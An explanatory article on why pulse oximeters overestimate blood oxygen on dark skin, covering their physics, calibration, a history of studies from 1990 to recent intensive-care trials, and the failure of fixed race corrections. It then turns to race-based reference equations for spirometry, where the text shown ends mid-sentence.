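# Why measuring devices failed some groups for decades, and what would expose such failures sooner in AI

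## How can a device be accurate on average and wrong for one group?

A subgroup failure occurs when a device or system works acceptably on average but much worse for an identifiable group of people. The best-known medical case is the pulse oximeter, a small clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The estimate tends to be too high for people with dark skin, so a nurse, or a patient at home, can overlook a dangerous shortage. Researchers have reported this for about four decades, as Martin, Doidge and colleagues point out in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026). Partly because of concern about skin pigmentation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical oximeters before sale, published draft recommendations for testing them, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

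The problem extends beyond oximeters. Laboratories long judged lung function against expected values that depended on a patient's recorded race. *Equity in medical devices*, a British panel's June 2023 report to the UK government, examined optical devices, medical devices that use artificial intelligence, and polygenic risk scores, which combine many small genetic effects into one estimate of disease risk. It concluded that bias can enter at every stage of a device's life, from the first concept to everyday use.

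### Error, bias and calibration

To tell whether a reading is wrong, you have to compare it with a reference standard, the best available measurement. For blood oxygen, the reference standard is a sample of arterial blood, which gives the arterial oxygen saturation, or SaO2. This is roughly the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has oxygen attached. SpO2 is the oximeter's estimate of the same quantity. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024) explains that taking the sample requires a needle in an artery. The oximeter is quick and needs no needle, so staff take no blood sample alongside most readings. That makes errors hard to see, because a display of 95% looks the same whether the patient's true saturation is 95% or 91%.

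The error of a reading is the reading minus the reference value. JCGM (2012), the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, divides error into two components. Systematic error stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement, and the estimate of it is called bias. Random error varies unpredictably and averages out to about zero over many readings. Its usual measure is the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 points, about two-thirds of readings fall within 2 points of their own average. Taking more readings reduces the effect of random error but does not reduce bias.

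Two groups can differ in average error but not in scatter. *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus, 2005) reports a laboratory study of three oximeters at very low saturations. The oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 3.56 points on dark skin and 0.37 on light skin, but the scatter was no larger on dark skin. An error like this can in principle be corrected, provided somebody knows that it exists and whose readings to correct.

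Calibration, as JCGM defines it, first establishes how an instrument's raw indications correspond to known values, then uses that relation to convert new indications into results. An oximeter needs calibration because it measures light rather than oxygen. Manufacturers therefore lower the oxygen supply of healthy volunteers under controlled conditions, take arterial samples as the saturation falls, and record the light signal that goes with each level of arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2). They build the resulting curve into every unit they sell. Each manufacturer fits its own curve to its own volunteers, according to *Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Finger Choice on Accuracy of Oxygen Saturation*, a 2024 paper on oximeter design.

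Those volunteers are an example of a reference population, the people whose measurements calibrate a device or define a normal result. The device is accurate for later wearers only to the extent that their bodies resemble the volunteers' in the ways that affect the signal.

### Signal, calibration and interpretation

The physical signal comes first. An oximeter sends red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen attached absorbs more of the infrared, and haemoglobin without it absorbs more of the red. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so a small part of the absorption pulses while skin, bone and venous blood contribute a steady background. For each colour the device divides the pulsing part (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then divides one result by the other:

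$$R = \frac{AC_{660}/DC_{660}}{AC_{940}/DC_{940}}$$

In theory, melanin, the pigment in skin, should cancel out of this calculation, because a steady filter that removes half of the red light halves both AC and DC and leaves their ratio unchanged. The FDA concludes that this cancellation appears to be insufficient in practice. Bickler and Tremper (2022) suggest one reason in *The Pulse Oximeter Is Amazing, but Not Perfect*. The red diode emits a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so light passing through dark skin has a slightly different colour, which can alter R. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023) add another reason in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*. Converting R to saturation assumes that the ratio between the distances red and infrared light travel through tissue is the same in everyone, but melanin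 influences those distances.

The device's calibration curve converts R into a displayed saturation, and a lower R gives a higher reading. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (2024) used a computer model of light passing through a finger. In the model, more melanin lowered R at the same true saturation, and the calibration curves for moderate and dark skin shifted away from the curve for light skin. Applying the light-skin curve to a dark-skinned patient therefore gives too high a reading. The model does not prove that melanin acts the same way in living fingers, but the direction of the error matches what clinicians observe.

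The same physics could have produced a different pattern of error. If manufacturers had fitted the curve to dark-skinned volunteers alone, light-skinned patients would have received readings that were too low. A curve fitted to an even mixture would have split the error between the two groups. Bickler and Tremper think early testing probably involved almost all white subjects, and conclude that patients with darker skin need a different curve.

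Problems with the signal and problems with the calibration also need different remedies. A light source with a narrower band of wavelengths would address the signal. A device that measured skin pigment and chose its calibration curve accordingly would address the calibration, and the FDA notes that this might work even if nobody understood the underlying mechanism. But changing the curve can't correct a signal that is mostly noise. The pulsing part of the signal shrinks when little blood reaches the finger, and the FDA cites a clinical study in which the racial differences appeared under those conditions.

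A correct measurement can still be misinterpreted. Laboratories report a vitamin level alongside a range for comparison, which usually comes from a reference population of healthy people. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) describes how laboratories take the middle 95% of that group's results as the reference interval, which many people still call the normal range. Under the standard guideline, that group should include at least 120 people. With 120, three results lie above the upper limit and three below the lower one, so a few people's results determine which values count as abnormal.

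Timbrell writes that Black people tend to have higher vitamin B12 concentrations than other groups, yet laboratories have drawn their reference ranges mainly from white populations. A Black patient whose level has dropped well below what is usual for them can still be within the range, and Timbrell thinks doctors have probably underdiagnosed deficiency as a result. The assay itself is accurate, so a technician who checked it against a perfect reference standard would find no error.

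Using a separate normal range for each group can correct the error if the groups' values differ for harmless reasons. But if one group's values differ because more of its members are ill, poor or exposed to something damaging, a separate range treats the effects of that harm as normal. The argument over race in lung function tests is largely about which explanation is right, and a more precise instrument cannot settle it.

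### From a small bias to a missed alarm

A bias of a point or two is trivial for many purposes, but it matters when a medical reading is near a decision threshold, a value at which the recommended action changes. During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England lent oximeters to patients at home and advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower.

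Take a patient whose true saturation is 91%, and suppose that the random error of the oximeter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The patient misses the alarm if the device reads above 94%. Without bias the readings centre on 91%, and 94% lies 1.5 standard deviations higher. About 7% of readings exceed it. Now add a bias of +1.5 points. The readings centre on 92.5%, the threshold is only 0.75 standard deviations away, and about 23% exceed it. The chance of a missed alarm has more than tripled. The same calculation for other patients gives:

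| True saturation | Reads above 94%, no bias | Reads above 94%, bias of +1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 16% | 40% |
| 91% | 7% | 23% |
| 90% | 2% | 11% |
| 88% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gap between groups in how often alarms fail is widest in percentage points for patients just below the threshold, but widest as a ratio for the sickest patients, whose alarms seldom fail.

Real devices behave similarly. Martin and colleagues tested five oximeter models from the English home scheme on 903 intensive care patients, pairing 11,018 readings with arterial samples and measuring skin tone with an instrument. Readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same SaO2. When SaO2 was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin, depending on the model, and in 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. Each model's rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times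 as high on dark skin as on light skin. Critically ill people often have poor circulation in their fingers, so the gap may be a different size in patients at home.

The usual summary figure for oximeters barely reflects such a difference. Accuracy root mean square, or ARMS, is the square root of the average squared difference between SpO2 and SaO2, pooled over all test readings. Within a single group, ARMS squared equals the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared. In the worked example, ARMS is 2.0 points for the group without bias and 2.5 for the group with it. If the second group supplies 15% of the readings, the pooled figure is about 2.1, well below the 3-point limit the FDA recommends for finger clips. Martin and colleagues found no clear and consistent pattern in ARMS across skin tones, because random error dominated it. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen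 saturation* (2022), a review of earlier studies by Shi and colleagues, similarly concluded that the average bias met international limits but could still affect decisions near a threshold.

Counting correct decisions can mislead even more. A device that reads high gives fewer false alarms, as Martin and colleagues also observed. Suppose 90% of patients have a true saturation of 96%, the other 10% are at 91%, and the alarm sounds at 94% or lower. Without bias, the device makes the wrong call for about 15% of patients, and nearly all of these errors are false alarms. With a bias of +1.5 points, it is wrong for only about 6%. The device therefore makes more correct decisions for a group in which it reads high, even though it misses more than three times as many of that group's sick patients.

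### Before and after approval

Most medical oximeters reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA reviews accuracy data, usually from a small group of healthy volunteers in a laboratory. Hospitals then use the device on newborns and on people with sepsis or respiratory failure, many of them taking drugs that affect circulation. The FDA says it is challenging to extrapolate from the volunteers to these patients. Clearance also covers only measuring oxygen saturation. As of early 2024, no oximeter legally on the US market was cleared to diagnose low blood oxygen, although clinicians use them to detect it every day.

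Monitoring after approval could close that gap. Passive surveillance relies on users or manufacturers to report problems. It works well for faults that people notice, such as a cracked casing or a blank screen, but poorly for readings that are plausible but wrong. Active surveillance collects and analyses performance data without waiting for a report. Hospital records are one source, since they hold both oximeter readings and blood results. However, the FDA points out that the two measurements are often about ten minutes apart, so some of the disagreement reflects real change in the patient.

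### What "undetected" can mean

People often say that a subgroup failure went undetected for decades. The phrase covers four different histories:

1. Nobody measured the failure. No one compared the device with a reference standard separately in the affected group.
2. Someone measured it, but the finding did not travel. It sat in a specialist journal or a company file, and most users never learned of it.
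3. The people who could have changed the device, its label or its use knew of the failure and did not act.
4. The definition of normal contained the failure. The difference between groups was in plain view, and experts took it for a fact about the patients.

Better testing would have shortened the first kind of delay but done little for the third. It might have found nothing in the fourth, since the measurements could all have been correct. The kinds of delay also leave different evidence. A published study proves that somebody measured the failure, but only a regulator's document, a manual or a textbook shows that the knowledge had reached people who could use it.

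The boundaries between these kinds of delay are not sharp. The kind of delay affecting a device can change over the years, and anaesthetists may know something that home users do not. Knowledge also comes in degrees. Martin and colleagues discuss two large clinical studies of oximeters. One, with 394 patients, found more bias on darker skin, and the other, with 400, found no effect of skin tone. Someone who read only the second study had a reason, though a poor one, to change nothing.

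## What was known about pulse oximeters, and when?

Before anyone had built a pulse oximeter, engineers knew that skin pigment interferes with optical measurements of blood oxygen. Researchers measured the resulting error in hospital patients in 1990, and in laboratories several times after that. The FDA warned users only after the covid-19 pandemic began. One reason so many people overlooked the error is that the physics of the device makes it smallest in well-oxygenated people, who are also the easiest to test.

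### How pigment gets past the ratio

An oximeter derives its reading from R, which compares the pulsing share of the red light with the pulsing share of the infrared. The reasoning behind R starts from the Beer–Lambert law, under which every layer of an absorbing substance removes the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If light of one wavelength enters a finger with intensity $I_0$, it leaves with intensity

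$$I = I_0 \times 10^{-(A + Kcd)}$$

Here A is the combined absorbance of skin, bone and venous blood, c is the concentration of haemoglobin in the arterial blood, d is the distance the light travels through that blood, and K measures how strongly the haemoglobin absorbs that wavelength. Each heartbeat lengthens d by a small amount, Δd. Because A multiplies the whole signal by a constant, dividing the pulsing part by the steady part removes it and leaves about 2.3KcΔd. Dividing the red result by the infrared one then removes c:

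$$R \approx \frac{K_{660}}{K_{940}} \times \frac{\Delta d_{660}}{\Delta d_{940}}$$

The first fraction depends on how much of the haemoglobin carries oxygen, which is what the user wants to know. Melanin was part of A, so in theory it has dropped out of the equation.

In a real finger, skin colour does affect the reading, partly because the red diode emits a band of wavelengths. Dark skin lets through a larger share of the longer wavelengths, which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. This lowers K for red, and therefore R, which raises the reading. Rea and Bierman (2023) attribute the bias to this effect in *Light source spectra are the likely cause of systematic bias*. Melanin can also change the second fraction by altering the light paths, and it weakens the signal, especially the red. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed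 With Race-Based Correction*, point out that a weaker signal contains proportionally more noise, which would make readings on dark skin more scattered as well as higher.

The calibration curve then turns a change in R into an error in the displayed saturation, and the same percentage change in R causes a larger error when the true saturation is lower. A common textbook approximation to the curve is SpO2 = 110 − 25R. Suppose that melanin lowers R by 7%. At a true saturation of 90%, R falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and the display shows 91.4%, an error of 1.4 points. At 65%, R falls from 1.80 to 1.67 and the display shows 68.2%, an error of 3.2 points. At a healthy saturation of 98%, the error would be less than a point.

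### The Hewlett-Packard ear oximeter

Early ear oximeters shone light through the ear and could track changes in a person's oxygen saturation but not measure its absolute value, partly because of skin pigment. *Continuous, Non-Invasive Measurements of Arterial Blood Oxygen Levels* (Merrick and Hayes, 1976) describes one remedy from the 1940s, in which the operator squeezed the blood out of the ear, measured how much light the bloodless tissue absorbed, and used that to correct later readings.

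Merrick and Hayes were engineers at Hewlett-Packard, and their article describes a different solution, the company's model 47201A. It measured light at eight wavelengths between 650 and 1,050 nanometres and calculated saturation as

$$S = 100 \times \frac{a_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{8} a_n \log T_n}{b_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{8} b_n \log T_n}$$

where $T_n$ is the fraction of light that gets through the ear at each wavelength. The engineers required the eight constants $a_n$ to add up to zero, and likewise the eight $b_n$. If something darkens the ear equally at every wavelength, all the logarithms fall by the same amount and the changes cancel. Melanin does not darken all wavelengths equally, so this condition alone would not have dealt with it. But the engineers found the constants by fitting them to measurements on real ears, and they chose volunteers to represent "a broad distribution of racial characteristics".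 The constants had to work across a range of skin colours. A device with two wavelengths has only one ratio to work with, and cannot separate the effects of pigment and oxygen in the same way.

The article also reports accuracy by race, with 248 of the 724 calibration measurements coming from Black subjects. The standard deviation was 2.08 points for Black subjects and 1.55 for everyone else, and the gap appeared in every range of saturation. The specification nevertheless stated the same accuracy regardless of skin pigmentation. The article does not list average errors for each group, so its table does not show whether the device also read high or low in one of them. *Ear oximetry* (1976), which reported an independent test on 52 people, described the Hewlett-Packard device as "relatively insensitive" to skin pigmentation.

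The instrument weighed 16.7 kilograms and cost $8,200. According to Hewlett-Packard's *Playing by Ear*, it remained the standard for oximetry for years, and clinical researchers used it to check the first pulse oximeters. The smaller devices that replaced it used only two wavelengths of light. They were cheaper and far easier to use, but they lacked the extra measurements that had helped to separate skin colour from blood colour.

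### Four studies before the pandemic

Pulse oximeters went on sale in the 1980s. In 1990 Jubran and Tobin published a study of 54 patients on ventilators. Doctors often set the oxygen supply of such patients by watching the oximeter, so an error in the reading leads to an error in treatment. The readings differed from arterial blood samples by an average of 3.3 points in Black patients and 2.2 in white patients. Errors of more than 4 points occurred in 27% of Black patients and 11% of white patients.

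Jubran and Tobin also found that keeping the oximeter reading at 92% reliably gave white patients enough oxygen but could leave Black patients with significant hypoxaemia. A target of 95% protected Black patients, but some of them then had arterial oxygen pressures as high as 198 torr, about twice the normal level, and too much oxygen can damage the lungs.

A year later, *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) compared the Hewlett-Packard device with a newer ear oximeter, the Biox IIA. Thirty-three young Black men pedalled exercise bicycles while breathing gas mixtures that simulated different altitudes.

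| Simulated altitude | Average SaO2 | Hewlett-Packard error | Biox IIA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | above 96% | −0.4 points | +2.1 points |
| 2,300 metres | 89 to 94% | −0.8 points | +3.5 points |
| 4,000 metres | 75 to 84% | −4.8 points | +9.8 points |

At the highest simulated altitude, the Biox would have read about 90% for a man whose true saturation was 80%. The Hewlett-Packard device read too low, so it was more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a shortage of oxygen. The experiment included no white volunteers, so its conclusion that both devices' errors were larger in Black people relies on a comparison with earlier research. Hard exercise may have contributed to the errors.

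The 2005 laboratory study *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* supplied the missing comparison between dark and light skin. Eleven people with dark skin and ten with light skin breathed low-oxygen mixtures while wearing three finger oximeters. At saturations of 60 to 70%, the Nonin read 2.35 points higher on dark skin than on light skin, the Novametrix 3.38 and the Nellcor 4.30. The difference was statistically significant at every saturation on the Nellcor, below 90% on the Novametrix, and only below 70% on the Nonin. For all three, the error from pigment grew roughly in proportion to the fall in saturation, as the calibration curve would predict.

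The researchers did the study because they had heard of "unacceptable errors" in Black wearers, and because most of the people they had tested over eighteen years had light skin (quoted in Moran-Thomas, 2020, *How a Popular Medical Device Encodes Racial Bias*). The volunteers were healthy and mostly medical students, so illness could not explain the result. The researchers recommended warning labels and suggested that manufacturers add an adjustment that users could switch on.

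The same San Francisco laboratory then tested 36 people, 17 of them women, for *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007). The error was largest in people with dark skin, smaller in those with intermediate skin and smallest in those with light skin. This graded pattern is better evidence that pigment causes the error than a difference between two groups, which might differ in other ways. The error also depended on the type of sensor. Across all volunteers, at saturations of 70 to 80%, a Masimo oximeter read 2.61 points too high with a clip and 1.58 points too low with a disposable sensor. In dark-skinned people at low saturation, estimates from different instruments differed by up to 10 points.

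### What changed in 2020

Moran-Thomas, an anthropologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bought an oximeter when covid-19 reached her household, and published her essay in August 2020. She asked manufacturers, doctors and regulators whether anyone had fixed the problem. In the 2000s, Nonin had tried to reduce the error in its devices. Another large manufacturer said it had reassuring internal data on one line of models, and several companies pointed her to a study of 35 infants. None sent her data showing that the error was gone. The leaflet with her oximeter mentioned dark nail polish but not dark skin. Bickler, who had led the 2005 study, told her: "Manufacturers, as a group, have not responded at all adequately to this problem."

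In December 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that cited her essay. They paired oximeter readings from existing hospital records with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. They had 10,789 pairs from their own hospital in 2020 and 37,308 from intensive care units in 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% when the oximeter read between 92 and 96%, a range most clinicians would find acceptable.

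| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and a score for circulatory failure barely changed them. Some doctors had already begun to suspect a problem. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a clinician who discussed his or her observations with David Wu at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas and learned that Wu was seeing the same thing.

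The letter's percentages show how often a reassuring reading was false, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust one. They are a weaker measure of the device itself, because they also depend on how often each group's saturation was truly low. For example, an oximeter might behave identically in two groups, showing 92 to 96% for 30% of samples with a saturation below 88% and for 40% of the other samples. If 3% of one group's samples are below 88%, then 2.3% of that group's readings of 92 to 96% are falsely reassuring. If 9% of the other group's samples are below 88%, the figure is 6.9%. The threefold gap would then come entirely from how often the patients' saturation was low. Patwari and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by studying the errors themselves, in about 218,000 pairs from the same multi-hospital database. Readings averaged 2.60 points too high in Black patients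 and 1.58 in white patients. Together with the laboratory studies, this makes it hard to attribute the Michigan result to sicker patients alone.

Researchers later examined whether the error changed treatment. The Boston Globe's *A blood-oxygen detector without racial bias* (2022) cites a study in which inaccurate readings made doctors about 25% less likely to recognise Black and Hispanic patients as eligible for covid-19 treatment. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, a 2025 paper on oximeter design, cites other work linking overestimated saturation to less supplemental oxygen, more organ dysfunction and more deaths. The link to treatment is more convincing, because staff base treatment partly on the reading. The link to deaths is harder to interpret, because severe illness reduces blood flow to the fingers and so can cause both a bad reading and a bad outcome.

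Payment rules can also depend on the reading. Moran-Thomas notes that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, would pay for oxygen at home at a reading of 88 or 89% but not at 90%. A reading two points too high would disqualify a patient whose true saturation is 88%. The Michigan researchers had the same worry about people with emphysema, according to the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*.

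### The best current measurements

Two recent studies avoided the main weaknesses of hospital records. In both, staff took the oximeter reading and the blood sample together, and researchers measured skin colour with an instrument instead of inferring it from race.

EquiOx enrolled 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco between 2022 and 2024. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* reports a median error of −1.7 percentage points over 1,760 observations, so the oximeters usually read too low. After adjustment, readings were about half a point higher on dark skin than on light skin, which made the average error smaller on dark skin. But 20% of readings were too high, and this dangerous kind of error was more common in patients with dark skin, low saturation, poor circulation in the finger, diabetes or a low body temperature.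 Hendrickson, who led the study, says in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers of validation studies. The root-mean-square error (ARMS) was 3.9 points. If the mean error was close to the median, random error of about 3.5 points accounts for most of that figure. Only 14% of the patients had dark skin, so the estimate for them is less certain than the total enrollment suggests.

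EXAKT, a study by Martin and colleagues of five home oximeters in 24 English intensive care units, had a larger share of such patients because the researchers deliberately recruited more of them. All five models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, with the crossover point varying by model. On dark skin every reading was higher, by the 0.6 to 1.5 points already mentioned. This made readings more accurate above the crossover point and less accurate below it. In both EXAKT and EquiOx, therefore, whether dark skin made an oximeter more or less accurate depended on whether the device already read too high or too low.

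The rate of missed alarms was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher on dark skin, depending on the model. That range is wide for a shift in readings of about one point, and much of it comes from each model's overall tendency to read high or low. The table shows two hypothetical oximeters, each with a random error of 2 points, and a patient whose true saturation is 91%. Both read 1.2 points higher on dark skin.

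| Oximeter | Skin | Bias | Reads above 94% | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tends to read low | Light | −1.0 | 2% | 2.2 |
| A, tends to read low | Dark | +0.2 | 8% | 2.0 |
| B, tends to read high | Light | +2.0 | 31% | 2.8 |
| B, tends to read high | Dark | +3.2 | 54% | 3.8 |

The gap in missed alarms between skin tones is 6 percentage points for oximeter A and 23 for oximeter B, although the difference in bias is the same for both. On oximeter A, ARMS is slightly better for dark skin even though the device misses low oxygen more than three times as often. Martin and colleagues also concluded from their data that neither bias nor ARMS adequately reflected the differences in diagnostic accuracy between skin tones.

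EXAKT's estimates of occult hypoxaemia are imprecise because only 95 of its 5,656 blood samples showed a saturation below 88%. The oximeters it tested were inexpensive home models, so its results may not apply to hospital equipment. There is less evidence on other devices, but it also suggests that they perform worse on dark skin. Martin and colleagues cite a laboratory test of 11 oximeters in which nine performed worse on the darkest skin. They also cite a study of only 12 patients in which one hospital model read considerably too high on dark skin.

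### Disputes over the evidence

Many of the studies recorded race rather than skin colour. People who share a racial label can have very different skin tones, which obscures any effect of pigment. Race is also associated with illnesses that affect circulation, which can make the effect of pigment look larger than it is. EquiOx allows a comparison of the two measures. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* reports an adjusted average error of −2.4 points for white patients and −1.5 for Black patients. That gap is 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 between light and dark skin. Studies based on race may therefore be right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size.

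Another objection to the studies of hospital records is the delay between the oximeter reading and the blood sample. Bickler and Tremper raised this in a commentary on one such study, by Burnett and colleagues. They added that nobody had controlled for movement, misplaced probes or poor circulation, and that the Black patients were ten years older on average. Mistimed samples certainly increase the number of large errors, but they would create a difference between races only if they affected one group more than the other, for example because its patients were less stable. Patwari and colleagues found similar results whether they allowed up to 5, 10 or 20 minutes between the reading and the sample, which suggests that timing explains little of the gap.

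Some manufacturers dispute that their own devices have the problem. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports the company's announcement that its oximeter was accurate across skin tones in INSPIRE, a feasibility study of 50 critically ill patients, and that no patient had occult hypoxaemia. This is real evidence because the patients were ill and the setting was an ordinary hospital. Respiratory Therapy, describing what appears to be the same project, reports that staff drew blood when the patients' care required it, including when their condition suddenly changed. But 50 patients are too few to rule out a rare failure. Zero cases among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the limit is higher for the dark-skinned patients alone.

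*Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues, 2024) reported a less favourable result from an independent, prospective experiment on volunteers. In those with dark skin and poor blood flow to the finger, a Masimo device missed 30.2% of hypoxaemia and a Nellcor device missed 7.9%, according to JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry's Color Bias*. With better blood flow, the devices missed about as much on dark skin as on lighter skin. In 2005, however, a Nellcor oximeter had shown the largest skin-colour error of the three tested. One model's result under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence about a company's other models.

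### Why subtracting a fixed amount does not work

If oximeters read too high in Black patients, the obvious remedy is to subtract the difference. Patwari and colleagues tested this on their 218,000 pairs. They treated the oximeter as an alarm for saturations below 88% and counted the true cases it caught and the false alarms it gave.

| Group | Alarm sounds below | True cases caught | False alarms |
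|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold by two points for Black patients has the same effect as subtracting two points from their readings. Either change nearly closes the gap with white patients in cases caught, but opens one in false alarms. No other threshold would equalise both, because Black patients' readings were more scattered as well as higher, and changing the threshold doesn't reduce the scatter. Their readings were off by more than 10 points 8.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% for white patients. For Asian patients, whose readings had a similar bias, a one-point shift brought both rates close to those of white patients, although the data were sparse.

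The 2005 laboratory study found no extra scatter on dark skin, which seems to contradict the hospital records. The results probably differ because the groups were made up differently. The laboratory compared healthy people at the two ends of the range of skin colour, under stable conditions. The hospital records group people with many skin tones under one label. These patients were measured with many different devices, and some had poor circulation. If the bias in the readings differs from person to person, the group will show more scatter even if each person's readings are consistent.

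No single number would be right to subtract, because the error changes with saturation, device and type of sensor. Above the tipping point in EXAKT, the oximeters already read too low, so subtracting would increase the error. A correction by race would also be the same for light-skinned and dark-skinned Black patients, and it is unclear what correction someone with parents of different races should get. Jubran and Tobin's higher target of 95% was in effect a three-point correction by race, and it gave some patients too much oxygen.

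### Which kind of delay was it?

By September 2021, the FDA had warned in a safety communication that pulse oximeters could be inaccurate, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2021), a health-law centre at Harvard. Jubran and Tobin's study had come out 31 years earlier. "We've known for decades," Hendrickson told reporters (Healio, 2025). That is true of researchers in her field, but the delay took a different form for other people.

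Moran-Thomas found the 1990 results in textbooks from 2019, yet several doctors she asked had never learned of them. People who bought an oximeter for home use were even less likely to find out if the leaflet, like hers, did not mention skin colour.

Manufacturers are harder to excuse, because their delay was mainly a failure to act on published knowledge. The 2005 study named three companies' devices and recommended warning labels, and Nonin's attempt to reduce the error shows that at least one company understood the problem.

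Before 2020, nobody had measured on a large scale how often the error hid dangerous hypoxaemia in ordinary hospital care. The multi-hospital records in the Michigan letter dated from 2014 and 2015, and a description of the database had appeared in 2018, so someone could have measured this earlier.

There was also a reasonable argument for doing nothing. The laboratory studies found the largest errors at saturations below 80%, where a reading a few points too high is still low enough to alarm staff and make them act. One critical care specialist told Moran-Thomas that the errors would not change her patients' care. The Michigan letter weakened that argument because it concerned readings of 92 to 96%, which do not alarm anyone. But Jubran and Tobin had already shown in 1990 that a reading of 92% could hide significant hypoxaemia in a Black patient on a ventilator.

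## Why did race correction of lung function tests last so long?

A spirometer, the instrument for testing lung function, can measure a breath correctly and still leave the patient with a wrong result. For decades, laboratories compared Black patients' measurements with lower expected values. The difference in measured lung function between groups was never hidden, and critics had offered social explanations for it before 1900. The correction lasted partly because researchers derived the expected values for Black patients from measurements of Black people, so any damage those people shared counted as normal.

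### How a breath becomes a result

The patient breathes in fully, then blows into a tube as hard and as long as possible. Optum Health Education's *Breaking Barriers* (2023) gives the two main measurements. FEV1, the forced expiratory volume in one second, is the most air the patient can blow out in the first second. FVC, the forced vital capacity, is all the air the patient can force out after a full breath. A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests obstruction, in which air leaves the lungs too slowly, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A low FVC with a normal ratio suggests restriction, in which the lungs hold too little air.

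Tall people have bigger lungs, and lung function declines with age, so a volume in litres means little by itself. Software therefore calculates a predicted value from a reference equation, which researchers have fitted to measurements of people who do not smoke and have no known lung disease. The inputs are age, sex, height and, in a race-specific equation, race. The simplest comparison is percent predicted:

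$$\text{percent predicted} = 100 \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{predicted value}}$$

Doctors usually treat a result of 80% or more of the predicted value as normal. A stricter statistical approach uses the lower limit of normal, the value that 5% of the reference population of the same age, sex and height fall below. This means that 5% of healthy people get an abnormal result by design.

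*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), an official statement of the American Thoracic Society, gives the example of a 54-year-old man who is 190 centimetres tall and has a forced vital capacity (FVC) of 3.90 litres. His doctor suspects disease of the lung tissue and will investigate further if his FVC is below 80% of the predicted value.

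| Reference equation (2012) | Predicted FVC | Percent predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Black patients | about 4.8 litres | 81% | Normal |
| Race-neutral average of four groups | about 5.3 litres | 74% | Further tests |
| For white patients | about 5.7 litres | 68% | Further tests |

The lower limit of normal changes in the same way. In another of their examples, a 40-year-old man six feet tall has an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The limit for him is 2.95 litres under the equation for Black patients and 3.56 litres under the equation for white patients. If healthy values follow a normal distribution, his FEV1 is at about the 26th percentile of the Black reference population and the 4th percentile of the white one.

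The ratio of FEV1 to FVC hardly differs between racial groups, so race correction has little effect on whether a doctor finds obstruction. It mainly affects whether the doctor suspects restriction and how severe any impairment appears.

### How race got into the equations

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1785 that enslaved people had deficient lungs, decades before the British physician John Hutchinson developed the spirometer in the 1840s. Hutchinson grouped his measurements by occupation. Samuel Cartwright, a Southern plantation doctor who defended slavery, built his own spirometer and grouped the measurements by race. He reported a 20% deficiency in Black people and, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), took this as evidence that they were biologically suited to enslavement. James McCune Smith, the first African American physician, disputed such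 claims at the time and proposed climate as an alternative explanation.

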